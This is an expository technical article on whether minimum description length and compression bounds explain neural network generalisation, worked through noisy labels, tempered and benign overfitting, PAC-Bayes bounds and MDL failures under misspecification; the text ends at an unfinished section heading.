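# When compression fails to explain generalisation: noisy labels, wrong priors, changing data and large batches

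## How short descriptions are supposed to produce good predictions

Machine learning fits a model to a finite set of examples, then uses it to make predictions about new ones. A model that predicts new examples well is said to generalise, and failure to generalise is usually measured by the generalisation gap, which is the error on new data minus the error on the training data. Large neural networks often have far more adjustable numbers (weights) than training examples, enough to store every answer, yet they tend to predict new data well. The theory of compression-based generalisation attributes this to regularisation, which is anything in training that favours some solutions over others that fit equally well. According to the theory, regularisation leads the network to a solution with a short description, and the solution predicts well because its description is short.

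Minimum description length (MDL) is the rule of choosing whichever hypothesis gives the shortest total description of the data. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) traces the idea to a 1978 paper by Jorma Rissanen. The theory has difficulty under four conditions: wrong labels in the training set, a prior or model that does not match the data, a data source that changes, and training that averages very many examples in each step.

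### Codes and priors

The oldest form of MDL is the two-part code. A sender and a receiver both have the same 50,000 photographs, but only the sender knows the labels. The sender transmits a hypothesis H, which takes L(H) bits, and then the labels D encoded with the help of H, which take L(D|H) bits. MDL selects the H with the smallest sum L(H) + L(D|H). If H assigns probabilities to labels, the second part takes −log₂ P(D|H) bits, so a confident correct prediction adds almost no bits and a confident mistake adds many. Some analyses multiply L(H) by a penalty weight λ, which is 1 in standard MDL. At λ = 0 the length of H is ignored, so a hypothesis that fits the labels perfectly is selected however long its description is.

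Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, illustrates the trade-off with curve fitting. A polynomial of high enough degree passes through every data point but has many coefficients to transmit, while a straight line takes few bits to transmit but leaves large errors to correct. The shortest total description usually lies somewhere between. The same arithmetic applies to labels. Listing 50,000 labels from ten classes takes 50,000 × log₂ 10, or about 166,000 bits. A 1,000-bit classifier that gets a tenth of them wrong needs roughly 39,000 more bits to mark and correct its mistakes, about 40,000 in all. A classifier that makes no mistakes gives a shorter total only if its own description takes less than that 40,000 bits.

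As Grünwald points out, a hypothesis can have a very long description under one code and quite a short one under another, and someone who has already seen the data can always give the best answer the codeword "1". We therefore have to choose the code before the data arrive. It also has to be a prefix code, in which no codeword is the beginning of another, so that the receiver knows where each one stops. For example, 0, 10 and 11 form a prefix code, but 0, 10 and 01 do not, because 01 begins with 0.

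Kraft's inequality settles which lengths a prefix code can have. Lengths L₁, L₂, … belong to some prefix code if and only if

$$\sum_i 2^{-L_i} \le 1.$$

*Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) gives a geometric argument. It treats each codeword as the opening digits of a binary fraction between 0 and 1, so a codeword of length L corresponds to an interval of width 2^−L. Because no codeword begins another, the intervals do not overlap, and their widths add up to at most 1. Conversely, if a set of lengths satisfies this inequality, we can place adjacent intervals of the matching widths starting from 0, widest first, and read off the codewords.

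A prior and a code are therefore two notations for the same thing. A prior is a set of weights on hypotheses, chosen before seeing the data and summing to at most 1. The numbers 2^−L, where L is the length of a hypothesis's codeword in bits, are such weights. Conversely, a hypothesis with prior weight p gets a codeword of −log₂ p bits, so a weight of 1/1,024 means 10 bits. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) states the standard result that the two are interchangeable up to rounding to whole bits. The broadest code is a programming language, and the length of the shortest program that produces an object is its Kolmogorov complexity. No procedure can compute that length for every object, but the size of any compressed file that reproduces the object, plus a constant for the decompressor, is an upper limit.

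### The Occam bound

Nothing so far ties shortness to accuracy on new data. The tie is a theorem. Fix a code, then draw n independent examples from one source. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis satisfies

$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{L \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where L is the hypothesis's own length in bits. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives the same statement with a prior weight P(h) in place of 2^−L.

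The proof starts with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages. For one hypothesis picked in advance, it limits the chance that the true error exceeds the training error by more than ε to e^(−2nε²). The proof then allows each hypothesis a failure chance of δ · 2^−L, which is larger for shorter hypotheses. By Kraft's inequality, these chances sum to at most δ. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to δ · 2^−L and solving for ε gives the square root in the bound.

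With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, a 1,000-bit hypothesis has a penalty of about 0.08, so if it makes no training errors, its test error is at most about 8%. At 10,000 bits the penalty is about 0.26. A hypothesis that lists the 50,000 ten-class labels takes about 166,000 bits and has a penalty of 1.07, which makes the bound vacuous because no error rate can exceed 1. The penalty reaches 1 at about 2.9 bits per training example, or 144,000 bits here.

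The bound assumes that the examples are independent and that the test data come from the same source as the training data. The labels don't have to be correct, but if they are noisy, test error is measured against labels as noisy as those in training. The prior doesn't have to match reality either. Wilson stresses that the formula allows any prior; a badly chosen one only makes the bound loose.

Trained networks seldom need exact weights, and PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" for probably approximately correct) turn this slack into a discount. They apply to a distribution Q over hypotheses instead of a single one, and they limit the average error of hypotheses drawn from Q. The price is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), a measure of how far Q departs from the prior P. A classic version, which Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain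 Generalization*, take as their starting point, has the penalty

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(n/\delta) + 2}{2n-1}}.$$

The divergence equals the average number of bits it takes to name a draw from Q, minus the entropy of Q, which is the number of bits saved because any draw will do. The result is multiplied by ln 2 because the formula uses natural logarithms. If 2^200 solutions of 1,000 bits each do equally well and Q spreads evenly over them, the divergence falls from 1,000 bits to 800. If Q sits on one hypothesis, the divergence is L ln 2 again, and the Occam bound returns with slightly different small terms. The solutions that benefit from spreading Q are flat ones, whose training loss barely rises when the weights move a little.

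### Weight decay as a code length

Ordinary training minimises a loss rather than a number of bits, often with weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights towards zero. A prior over the weights connects this procedure to description length. Suppose the prior for each weight w is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The negative logarithm of its density is w²/(2σ²) plus a constant, so minimising the training loss plus a multiple of the squared weights amounts to finding the most probable weights under that prior. More generally, Grünwald and Roos state that a penalised fit coincides with the Bayesian's most probable hypothesis whenever the penalty comes from a probability density.

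A density, however, is not yet a probability, and a real number in full precision takes infinitely many bits. To get a code one has to round every weight to a grid of some spacing ε. If the grid is fine compared with σ, then k weights cost about

$$L(w) \approx \frac{\|w\|^2}{2\sigma^2 \ln 2} + k \log_2 \frac{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}{\varepsilon} \ \text{bits}.$$

With the prior and the grid fixed, weight decay lowers only the first term. For a million weights and a grid spacing of σ/16, the second term is about 5.3 million bits even if every weight is zero. That is about 37 times the length at which the Occam bound for 50,000 examples becomes vacuous. A small norm therefore gives a short code only if the network also tolerates coarse rounding, still works with most of its weights removed, or has some other regularity that a compressor can exploit. Experiments are needed to determine whether weight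 decay produces any of these properties.

### The prequential code

The prequential code is another way to measure description length, without transmitting weights. It sends the labels in order, encoding each with the predictions of a model trained on the labels already sent. The receiver trains the same model on the same labels, so it can decode the next one.

Coin tosses illustrate the link between short descriptions and good predictions. Suppose a model uses Laplace's rule, which gives heads probability (heads so far + 1)/(tosses so far + 2), and the sequence is three tails, one head, four tails. The successive outcomes get probabilities 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 1/5, 4/6, 5/7, 6/8 and 7/9. Their product is 1/72, which gives a code length of 6.2 bits, compared with 8 bits for a plain list. The head accounts for 2.3 of the 6.2 bits and the last tail for only 0.4. Grünwald shows that the raw frequency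 of heads, without the added 1 and 2, would have given the first head probability zero and therefore an infinite code length.

In a prequential code, the model predicts each label before seeing it, so overfitting makes the code longer. For well-behaved models with k parameters, the total exceeds the best fit in hindsight by about (k/2) log₂ n bits, so the parameters still add length, through poor early predictions. For neural networks, the prequential code can be much shorter than the two-part code, because a network with a vast number of weights can predict well early on even if standard compressors barely shrink its weight file. Prequential length measures how quickly a learner picks up the pattern in the labels, and it cannot be used as L in the Occam bound.

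### Why random labels resist compression

Labels chosen at random contain no pattern, so they can almost never be compressed much. Counting the possible descriptions proves this. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−k) descriptions shorter than n−k bits. Any code fixed in advance can therefore shorten fewer than one string in 2^k by more than k bits. For k = 20, that is less than one in a million.

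Lotfi and colleagues conclude that if almost no random labelling has a short description, then almost any model that fits random labels perfectly must be about as long as the labels. This is because a model, together with corrections for its mistakes, is itself a description of the labels it predicts. For the 50,000 ten-class labels above, that length is around 166,000 bits. Experiments on shuffled labels show that networks can achieve such fits, and the bound cannot give a useful guarantee for those networks.

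If a fifth of the 50,000 labels are wrong, each replaced at random by one of the other nine classes, describing the noise alone takes about 68,000 bits. A solution that interpolates fits every training label, including the wrong ones, so it has to contain those bits somewhere. The Occam penalty is then at least about 0.69. A two-part code with λ = 1 gains nothing from storing the wrong labels in the hypothesis, because they take as many bits there as in the list of corrections.

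### Bounds on real networks

For a long time, bounds of this kind were too loose to be informative for networks of practical size. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, obtained the first informative one for ImageNet, a set of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They removed two thirds of the weights of a small network, rounded the rest to a small set of values and compressed the result to 452 KiB. Because the network tolerated noise in its weights, the PAC-Bayes calculation subtracted 102 KiB, leaving an effective size of 350 KiB. The resulting upper bound on the error was 96.5%, compared with an error of 99.9% for guessing. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, the same method gave a bound of 46% at 6.23 KiB.

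Lotfi and colleagues compressed their networks much further. They trained each network inside a random subspace, so that a few thousand numbers determined all the weights, and rounded those numbers to a handful of learned levels. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, they used 3,500 numbers and seven levels. They also counted the bits needed to record their choice of settings. The table gives upper limits on test error, in per cent, at 95% confidence. The older values for the middle three datasets come from Lotfi and colleagues' comparison.

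| Dataset | Guessing | Zhou and colleagues | Lotfi and colleagues, prior fixed before the data | Lotfi and colleagues, prior trained on part of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | about 90 | 46 | 11.6 | 1.4 |
| FashionMNIST | 90 | 91.6 | 32.8 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90 | 100 | 58.2 | 16.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99 | 100 | 94.6 | 44.4 |
| ImageNet | 99.9 | 96.5 | 93.5 | 40.9 |

The bounds in the last column look far better, but they explain much less about why the network predicts well. Lotfi and colleagues trained a network on one part of the data, centred the prior on that network, and computed the bound on the rest. Almost all the learning happened in the first step, which the bound does not count, so the divergence fell close to zero. The result is close to an ordinary check on held-out data, which confirms that the network predicts well but doesn't explain why. Lotfi and colleagues rightly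 make this criticism themselves, and it means that only the fourth column tests the theory.

Those values are real evidence, but only about the compressed network. The CIFAR-10 solution takes 1.2 KB, about 9,800 bits, for which the simple Occam penalty is 0.26. An error limit of 58.2% therefore implies that the compressed network misclassifies roughly a third of its training images. The guarantee does not cover the more accurate original network, which is the one people would use. Lotfi and colleagues leave open whether a bound on the compressed network can be carried over to the original.

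Their two-part code for the labels is more encouraging. The CIFAR-10 labels take 20.3 KB as a plain list, but the best network plus the corrections takes only 8.6 KB, so the real labels have the regularity that the counting argument rules out for random ones. Structure in the images matters too. Convolutional networks, which are built around the spatial layout of a picture, compressed better than plain networks of equal size on normal images, but lost that advantage when the experimenters scrambled the pixels.

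### Wilson's case for soft preferences

Wilson, who helped derive the 2022 bounds, uses these results to argue more generally that controlling overfitting does not require restricting which solutions a model can represent, the approach older theory took. He proposes letting the model represent any solution and adding a soft preference for simple ones among those that fit the data.

Wilson's main example is a polynomial of very high degree with a penalty Σ γ^j w_j², where w_j is the coefficient of x^j and γ is greater than 1, so that higher powers are penalised more heavily. The model recovers a straight line from points that lie on one, yet a version of degree 150 also fits pure noise. It can memorise in both cases, and the data determine whether it does. Plain weight decay penalises every coefficient equally, which Wilson considers a bad prior for polynomials and blames for a well-known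 textbook result in which Bayesian model selection favours a middling degree. His argument therefore supports the claim that the right kind of preference leads to good predictions, not that regularisation in general does.

Two of Wilson's supporting points are weaker than they look. To show that compression bounds can be tight, he cites a bound of 16.6% for CIFAR-10, but that bound uses a prior trained on part of the data. Without that training, the bound is 58.2%, and this is the figure relevant to his thesis. He also says that larger networks, once trained, take less memory to store than smaller ones. In the 2022 experiments, however, compressed size rose slowly with network width, so the bounds were tightest for smaller networks than the ones that predict best. He does cite later bounds for language models that tighten as the models get larger.

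### Three ways the account can fail

The Occam bound implies that a short hypothesis that fits the training data should predict well, but not the converse. Compression-based generalisation also claims, without support from any theorem here, that regularised training finds such a hypothesis and that trained networks predict well because the hypotheses they learn are short.

The first way this account can fail is that regularisation does not lead to a solution with a short description. For example, weight decay could lower the norm of the weights but leave the code long.

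The compression explanation can also fail when a short solution predicts badly. This is consistent with the bound if the solution fits the training data poorly, if there are too few training examples for its length, or if the test data come from a different source.

A solution with no short description may still predict well. A bound too loose to guarantee anything does not imply a large error, and Lotfi and colleagues explicitly make no claim that good generalisation requires compressibility. A network that fits tens of thousands of wrong labels exactly and still predicts well would not contradict any theorem, but something other than a short description would have to explain its success.

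## Proofs about the shortest solution that fits noisy labels

Suppose a learner picks the shortest hypothesis that fits every training label, including the wrong ones. In terms of the two-part code, this is MDL with a penalty weight of 0. Because the hypothesis has to contain the noise, the penalty in the Occam bound does not shrink to zero as the number of examples grows. The question is how much the stored noise harms predictions.

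In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) classify learning methods by their error as the number of training examples grows without limit. Overfitting is benign if the error approaches that of the best possible predictor, catastrophic if it approaches that of random guessing, and tempered if it settles in between. The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, is tempered because it copies wrong labels about as often as they occur. A polynomial forced through every noisy point is catastrophic. Some weighted averages of the training labels are benign because the fitted curve has a narrow spike at each wrong label and follows the smooth average everywhere else.

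### A short program that fits every label

*Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length* (Manoj and Srebro, 2023) proves that the shortest program that fits noisy labels is tempered. The proof covers binary labels and allows any program in a general-purpose programming language as a hypothesis. It assumes that no input occurs twice with different labels, since no program could fit both.

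The proofs first show that a fairly short program can fit the data. Suppose the labels of 50,000 examples follow a simple rule, except for 5,000 that are wrong. A program can fit them all by combining the rule with a list of exceptions, which has to identify each exceptional input. Even if the inputs are so varied that about 31 bits each are enough to tell them apart, the list takes about 155,000 bits.

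The pattern of right and wrong labels contains much less information than that. It takes about H(p) bits per example, where p is the fraction of wrong labels and H is the binary entropy,

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

For p = 0.1 this is 0.47 bits per example, or about 23,450 bits in total. Manoj and Srebro get close to this length by storing the exceptions without naming any inputs. They use functions that give every possible input a random bit, which is 1 with probability 0.1. The chance that such a function gives 1 on exactly the 5,000 mislabelled examples and 0 on the other 45,000 is 0.1^5,000 × 0.9^45,000, or about 2^−23,450. A collection of somewhat more than 2^23,450 of these functions should therefore include one that matches all 50,000 values. The program only needs to store that function's position in the collection, which takes a little over 23,450 bits.

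The program also needs a description of the collection. Manoj and Srebro prove that a suitable collection exists but do not construct one, so their program searches through all collections in a fixed order and uses the first that works for every dataset of the given size. The instruction for this search is short, although carrying it out would take an extremely long time. The finished program computes the rule's answer and reverses it wherever the chosen function gives 1. Its length is the length of the rule, plus H(p) bits per example, plus terms that grow only logarithmically, and the shortest program that fits the data can be no longer than this.

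### From length to error

The second step turns this length into a limit on the error. Suppose a program is wrong on a fraction q of new examples. Because it makes no mistakes on the training set, every training example must lie in the remaining fraction 1 − q. Knowing the program therefore provides at least −log₂(1 − q) bits of information about each training example. A program cannot carry more information than its length, so for n examples

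$$-\log_2(1-q) \le \frac{\text{length of the program}}{n}.$$

Let L* be the error of the best rule on new data with labels as noisy as those in training. As n grows, the length of the rule itself becomes negligible per example, and H(L*) bits per example remain. Substituting this into the inequality gives a limiting error of at most

$$1 - 2^{-H(L^*)}.$$

This is about 0.28 when L* is 0.1 and about 0.39 when L* is 0.2. It is always below 0.5 if L* is, so the shortest program beats guessing. With the same program length, the square-root version of the Occam bound would give 0.40 and just over 0.50, so it would not guarantee better than guessing when L* is 0.2.

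The formula covers any kind of noise, including labelling mistakes that depend on the input in complicated ways. If each label is flipped at random with the same probability, Manoj and Srebro derive an exact limit, 2L*(1 − L*). The table compares the two.

| Error of the best rule, L* | Upper limit for any noise, 1 − 2^(−H(L*)) | Exact limit for random flips, 2L*(1 − L*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.054 | 0.020 |
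| 0.05 | 0.180 | 0.095 |
| 0.10 | 0.278 | 0.180 |
| 0.20 | 0.394 | 0.320 |
| 0.30 | 0.457 | 0.420 |

The limit is exact because the shortest program is barely longer than the H(L*) bits per example needed to record the random flips. It has no room to record which inputs were in the training set, so it cannot behave differently on other inputs. It therefore departs from the true rule in a fraction L* of new cases, as it does on the training set. Its prediction differs from a new noisy label when exactly one of the two departs from the rule, which happens with probability 2L*(1 − L*). Against correct test labels, the program's error is L*, whereas the true rule's error is zero.

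A program that applies the true rule and lists the wrong labels as exceptions predicts as well as the true rule alone, because new inputs are almost never on the list. But in the example above, it is more than six times as long as the shortest program that fits the labels. When the learner has to fit every wrong label, choosing the shortest program therefore makes its predictions worse.

### When the limit is better or worse

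The error of the shortest program that fits noisy labels depends on where the noise is as well as how much there is. Manoj and Srebro describe a source in which only some inputs have noisy labels. If a fair coin decides the labels of a fifth of the inputs and the rest are always correct, the best rule has an error of 0.1, and so does the shortest program that fits everything. The noise it stores affects predictions only on inputs whose labels are unpredictable anyway. If the same overall error comes from flipping every label with probability 0.1, the limit for the shortest program is 0.18.

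No one yet knows whether the shortest program's error can exceed 2L*(1 − L*) for any source. Manoj and Srebro show that neither of the two steps in their proof can be improved much on its own, but an argument that treats length and error together might give a tighter limit for general noise.

The guarantee also depends on the description language. A general-purpose language can always add exceptions to a good rule, but a more restricted language may not be able to. In *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, Zhu and Srebro (2025) construct a case with one good rule and infinitely many bad ones. The good rule cannot fit the noisy labels, and the language cannot add exceptions to it. Some bad rule eventually fits all the labels by chance, so the learner has to choose it. The limiting error can then be arbitrarily close to 1,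 so a preference for short descriptions does not guarantee low error by itself. Increasing the weight of the penalty on description length at a suitable rate as the number of examples grows avoids the problem, because the learner can then leave the wrong labels unfitted.

### Small networks and random networks

Programs that take astronomically long to run are a poor model of neural networks. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) proved similar results for networks whose weights are all 0 or 1. Each neuron adds up the inputs whose weight is 1, multiplies the sum by −1, 0 or 1, adds a whole number, and outputs 1 if the result is positive. A small network of this kind, called the teacher, generates the correct labels, and noise then flips a fraction ε of them, where ε is less than one half.

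Harel and colleagues build a network that fits the noisy labels out of three parts:

- One group of neurons copies the teacher.
- A separate group, 14 layers deep, stores the flips. For every training input it outputs 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if it is right.
- Two final layers compute the exclusive or (XOR) of these outputs, which keeps the teacher's answer when the stored bit is 0 and reverses it when the bit is 1.

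The middle part serves the same purpose as Manoj and Srebro's random function. It uses a generator that expands a stored seed into a long table of bits. The generator is chosen so that some seed gives the right bit for every training input, and the network computes only the entry it needs. This part takes about H(ε) weights per training example, which is close to the minimum possible because each weight is one bit. The construction appears only in the proof. Experiments, such as those on arithmetic tasks, are needed to find out whether trained networks contain separate parts for the rule and its exceptions.

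The smallest network of a given depth that fits the data has at most as many weights as this construction. The argument from length to error then gives the same error limits as for programs: at most 1 − 2^(−H(ε)) for any noise, and exactly 2ε(1 − ε) for independent random flips.

These results hold only within a certain range of sample sizes. If the inputs have d binary digits, the number of examples must be much greater than both d² log d and a power of the teacher's size. It must also be much smaller than 1/√P, where P is the probability of the most common input, because otherwise the same input is likely to appear twice with contradictory labels. For inputs of 100 digits that are all equally likely, this upper limit is about 2^50, which is not very restrictive. The results also require a network with at least 16 layers.

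Harel and colleagues then consider a network whose size is chosen in advance, possibly with many more weights than examples. They draw it uniformly at random from all the weight settings that fit the training labels. The limiting errors are the same as for the smallest network, provided that the layers are wide enough and the number of neurons is small compared with the number of examples.

This works because setting an unneeded neuron's multiplier to 0 switches it off, and its incoming weights can then take any values without changing the output. A small solution inside a large network therefore corresponds to very many weight settings, and a random draw is likely to give a network that behaves comparably well. A function that occupies a large share of the possible settings has a large prior weight and hence a short code. The compression argument still applies here, but no part of the training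 procedure has to search for a short solution.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the weights become more precise. With Q possible values per weight, the general limit is roughly 1 − Q^(−H(ε)). At a noise rate of 0.1, this is 0.28 for two values and 0.48 for four. With 16 values it exceeds 0.7, which is useless for two classes because random guessing has an error rate of 0.5. Harel and colleagues attribute this to their construction, which does not use the extra precision to make the network smaller.

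Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extended the random-draw argument to networks with continuous weights. Exact copies of a small network then have zero volume among all weight settings, so they showed that a copy still works when every weight varies slightly. Their networks predict numbers, and an adversary may alter a fraction ε of the training labels by a bounded amount. The chance that a random network misses the true value by more than a set tolerance is at most about Wε, up to logarithmic factors, where W is the network's width. This guarantee is weak, because at a width of 100 it is informative only if well under 1% of the labels are wrong.

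### A case where overfitting is benign

A learner can sometimes fit noisy labels without lasting harm to its predictions. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, studied linear prediction with more weights than examples. Many settings of the weights then fit the training data exactly, and the learner chooses the one with the smallest norm. They found the conditions under which the learner's error approaches that of the best linear predictor, even though the learner reproduces every noisy label.

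The conditions concern how the inputs vary. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions (here λ is a variance, not the penalty weight). For the directions after the first k, Bartlett and colleagues define two effective ranks:

$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{\left(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}.$$

If all the remaining directions have equal variance, both ranks are just the number of those directions. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a fixed multiple of n. The noise then adds an error proportional to

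$$\frac{k^*}{n} + \frac{n}{R_{k^*}}.$$

Overfitting is benign if both terms tend to zero and the total variance divided by the largest λ is small compared with n. The data must therefore have a few important directions and very many unimportant ones.

Suppose there are 1,000 examples, 10 directions with variance 1, and a million directions with variance 0.00001. Then k* is 10 and R_{k*} is a million, so the two terms are 0.01 and 0.001. The weights that reproduce the noise are spread over the million weak directions. A new input has very little in common with any particular training input along those directions, so the stored noise hardly affects its prediction.

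The condition is hard to satisfy if the input distribution stays fixed as more examples arrive. Variances that fall as 1/(k ln² k) satisfy it, but variances that fall as 1/k² do not. The condition is much easier to satisfy if the number of dimensions grows faster than the number of examples. Mallinar and colleagues object that real tasks have a fixed dimension, so results that rely on growing dimensions may be of little use for predicting what happens when more data arrive.

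### Stored noise and expressed noise

Any solution that fits every noisy label has to store the noise, so the minimum-norm solution does not have a short description even though its norm is small. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, measures how much a trained model stores by the information it provides about the training labels, given the inputs. For classification, label noise accounts for exactly n times the average uncertainty of a label given its input, whether or not overfitting is benign.

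The difference is in how much of the noise affects new predictions. Nikolaou fixes a new input, imagines retraining the learner on many fresh samples, and measures the entropy of its predictions for that input. He calls this entropy the expressed information, and it is zero if every sample leads to the same prediction. For two classes, it determines the excess error exactly if we also know how predictable each label is and where the learner's most common prediction is wrong.

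In a test with 4,096 examples and an average noise rate of 15%, each fully interpolating learner had to store about 2,437 bits of label noise. The nearest-neighbour rule expressed 0.64 bits per prediction, and its error was 0.125 above the best possible. An artificial learner that stored the training labels in a table but used a majority vote for new inputs expressed 0.007 bits per prediction, with an excess error of 0.001. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, came close to this, with 0.045 bits and an excess error of 0.005. Description length cannot account for these differences if the noise sets the same minimum for all the learners.

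### What training finds

These theorems describe the solutions a learner would choose if it could search without limit, but no procedure can carry out that search for the shortest program. Madhow and Wang acknowledge that drawing a network uniformly from all those that fit the data is infeasible, and they use the idea to separate the effect of the architecture from that of the training method. Harel and colleagues concede that their networks may be impractical for real datasets. Gradient descent starts from particular weights and follows the slope of the loss, and these proofs don't imply that it ends near the shortest solution or at a typical one. Linear regression is an exception, because gradient descent started from zero reaches the minimum-norm solution.

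Theory that follows gradient descent directly has so far covered simpler networks. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) reports that in existing analyses of shallow networks, fitting the noisy labels eventually makes predictions worse, but its own experiments with large image classifiers found little such harm. One of its training sets has 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels, and 1,400 automobiles labelled cat or dog at random, so the random labels are confined to a fifth of the images. Fitting noisy labels arranged this way also doesn't worsen the predictions of Manoj and Srebro's shortest program. Harmless overfitting on such data therefore does not show that a network would predict equally well if the wrong labels were scattered among the cats and dogs.

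## Proofs about wrong models and wrong priors

Standard MDL, with a penalty weight of 1, can list wrong labels as corrections instead of fitting them. But if the probability model behind the code is wrong, MDL can keep selecting a bad hypothesis even when a better one is available, however many examples there are.

### Low prior weight and misspecification

A "wrong prior" can mean that the prior gives the right hypothesis a small weight, and so a long description. It can also mean that none of the model's distributions matches the source of the data. This second problem is called misspecification, and changing the prior's weights can't remove it.

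Giving the right hypothesis a small prior weight adds a fixed number of bits to its description, and the effect of those bits becomes negligible as the data grow. If the description is 1,000 bits longer than it would be under a better prior, the Occam bound on the error rises by at most 0.59 with 1,000 examples, 0.08 with 50,000 and 0.02 with a million. Changing the description language also adds at most a fixed number of bits, because a program written in one general-purpose language can run in any other with an interpreter. The interpreter may be long compared with a small dataset, but its length does not grow with the data.

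Misspecification can mislead a learner even in a very simple model. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) considers a learner who believes that a coin lands heads with probability either 0.2 or 0.8. If the true probability is 0.8, 50 tosses are almost always enough to identify it. If the true probability is 0.6, then 0.8 is still the better answer, but 50 tosses fail to favour it about one time in ten. If the coin is fair, both answers are equally bad, yet at any given time there is a substantial chance that the learner is almost certain of one of them.

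With a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the learner eventually finds the better answer. A bad hypothesis can look good by luck for a while, but there are few chances for this to happen with only two hypotheses. When the list of bad hypotheses is infinite, others can look good by luck at every sample size.

### A bad classifier that fits by luck

Grünwald and Langford (2004), in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, used this idea to prove that standard MDL can keep failing however much data it gets. Their learner picks the binary classifier with the shortest two-part code. The first part names the classifier c and takes −log₂ P(c) bits, where P is the prior. The second part corrects the classifier's mistakes on the training labels. If c gets k of the m labels wrong, there are m-choose-k possible sets of mistakes, so the corrections take about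 m H(k/m) bits, where H is the binary entropy.

The list contains one good classifier, with error μ on new data, and infinitely many bad ones, each with a larger error μ′. Every classifier has its own binary feature of the input and simply outputs that feature. Nature produces an example as follows:

- A fair coin decides the correct label.
- A second, biased coin makes the example "hard" with probability 2μ′ and "easy" otherwise.
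- On an easy example, all the bad classifiers are right. On a hard one, each of them guesses independently.
- The good classifier is wrong with probability μ on every example, easy or hard.

With μ = 0.2, μ′ = 0.35 and 1,000 training examples, about 700 of the examples are hard. Each bad classifier guesses all 700 correctly with probability 2^−700, so one of the first 2^700 or so bad classifiers is likely to fit all 1,000 labels. Stating its position in the list takes about 700 bits. The good classifier has a short description but makes about 200 mistakes, and correcting them takes 1,000 × H(0.2), or about 722 bits. MDL therefore chooses the bad classifier, which has an error of 35% on new data, compared with 20% for the good one.

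With 1,000 examples the difference is small enough for chance, or for the smaller terms left out here, to reverse it. But both totals grow in proportion to m. With 100,000 examples the bad classifier is ahead by about 2,200 bits, and the lead keeps growing. In general, the bad classifier costs about 2μ′m bits and the good one about m H(μ), so MDL makes the wrong choice whenever

$$\mu' < \frac{H(\mu)}{2}.$$

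The largest extra error in this construction is about 0.16, at μ = 0.2. Grünwald and Langford prove that for all large m the probability of choosing a bad classifier is at least 1 − 3e^(−2√m). As m grows, the learner keeps switching from one classifier that fits the data well by chance to another, because each does worse on new examples.

The proof also covers Bayesian learners. A Bayesian learner multiplies the prior weight of each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis gives to the data, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The new weights are called the posterior. Grünwald and Langford show that the most probable classifier under the posterior is a bad one, and that averaging the predictions of all the classifiers does not help. To make the average fail, they make the bad classifiers slightly worse than guessing on hard examples, so a vote among them also gives the wrong answer.

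A short proof using the prequential code bounds the number of mistakes the averaged predictions can make. Whenever the Bayesian learner predicts a label wrongly, it gave the true label a probability of at most one half, so that label takes at least one bit to encode. The whole sequence of m labels takes at most about m H(μ) bits, because the good classifier alone achieves that. The learner therefore makes at most about m H(μ) mistakes. This guarantee is better than random guessing only if μ is below about 0.11.

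### The false assumption

A code that uses m H(k/m) bits for corrections corresponds to a probability model in which each label is the classifier's answer, flipped with the same probability whatever the input. In Grünwald and Langford's example, no classifier on the list fits this model. The bad classifiers make all their mistakes on hard examples. The good one errs equally often on easy and hard examples, but its errors can be predicted from the other features, because all the bad classifiers agree on the right answer on an easy example.

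Grünwald and Langford also show that MDL can fail when the learner ignores no useful features. In this variant of the example, the good classifier is right on every easy example and errs on the hard ones with probability μ/(2μ′), or about 0.29 for the numbers above. No predictor can do better than this classifier, and the model is wrong only because the noise is uneven.

The theorem holds even if the prior gives the good classifier a weight of 99%, so a low prior weight doesn't explain the failure. If the model were correct, any positive prior weight would be enough for the posterior to concentrate on the good classifier, by a classical theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins.

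The proof depends on how much weight the prior gives to bad classifiers far down the list. Grünwald and Langford use a prior with a heavy tail, under which naming the kth classifier takes only slightly more than log₂ k bits. Rissanen's standard code for whole numbers has this property. If the weights fall faster, as 1/k^d, naming a classifier takes d times as many bits, and the proof works only for μ′ below H(μ)/(2d). With d = 2, this limit leaves no possible error rate for a bad classifier when μ = 0.2, and only a narrow range when μ = 0.1. The list must also contain enough bad classifiers that, at every sample size, some fit the data well by chance. With a finite list, MDL eventually chooses the best classifier.

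As data accumulate, the details of the prior stop mattering if the model is correct, but they can matter indefinitely if it is wrong. The choice of description language is harmless in the long run only if the model is correct or the penalty on length is heavy enough.

### Choosing by the bound instead of the code length

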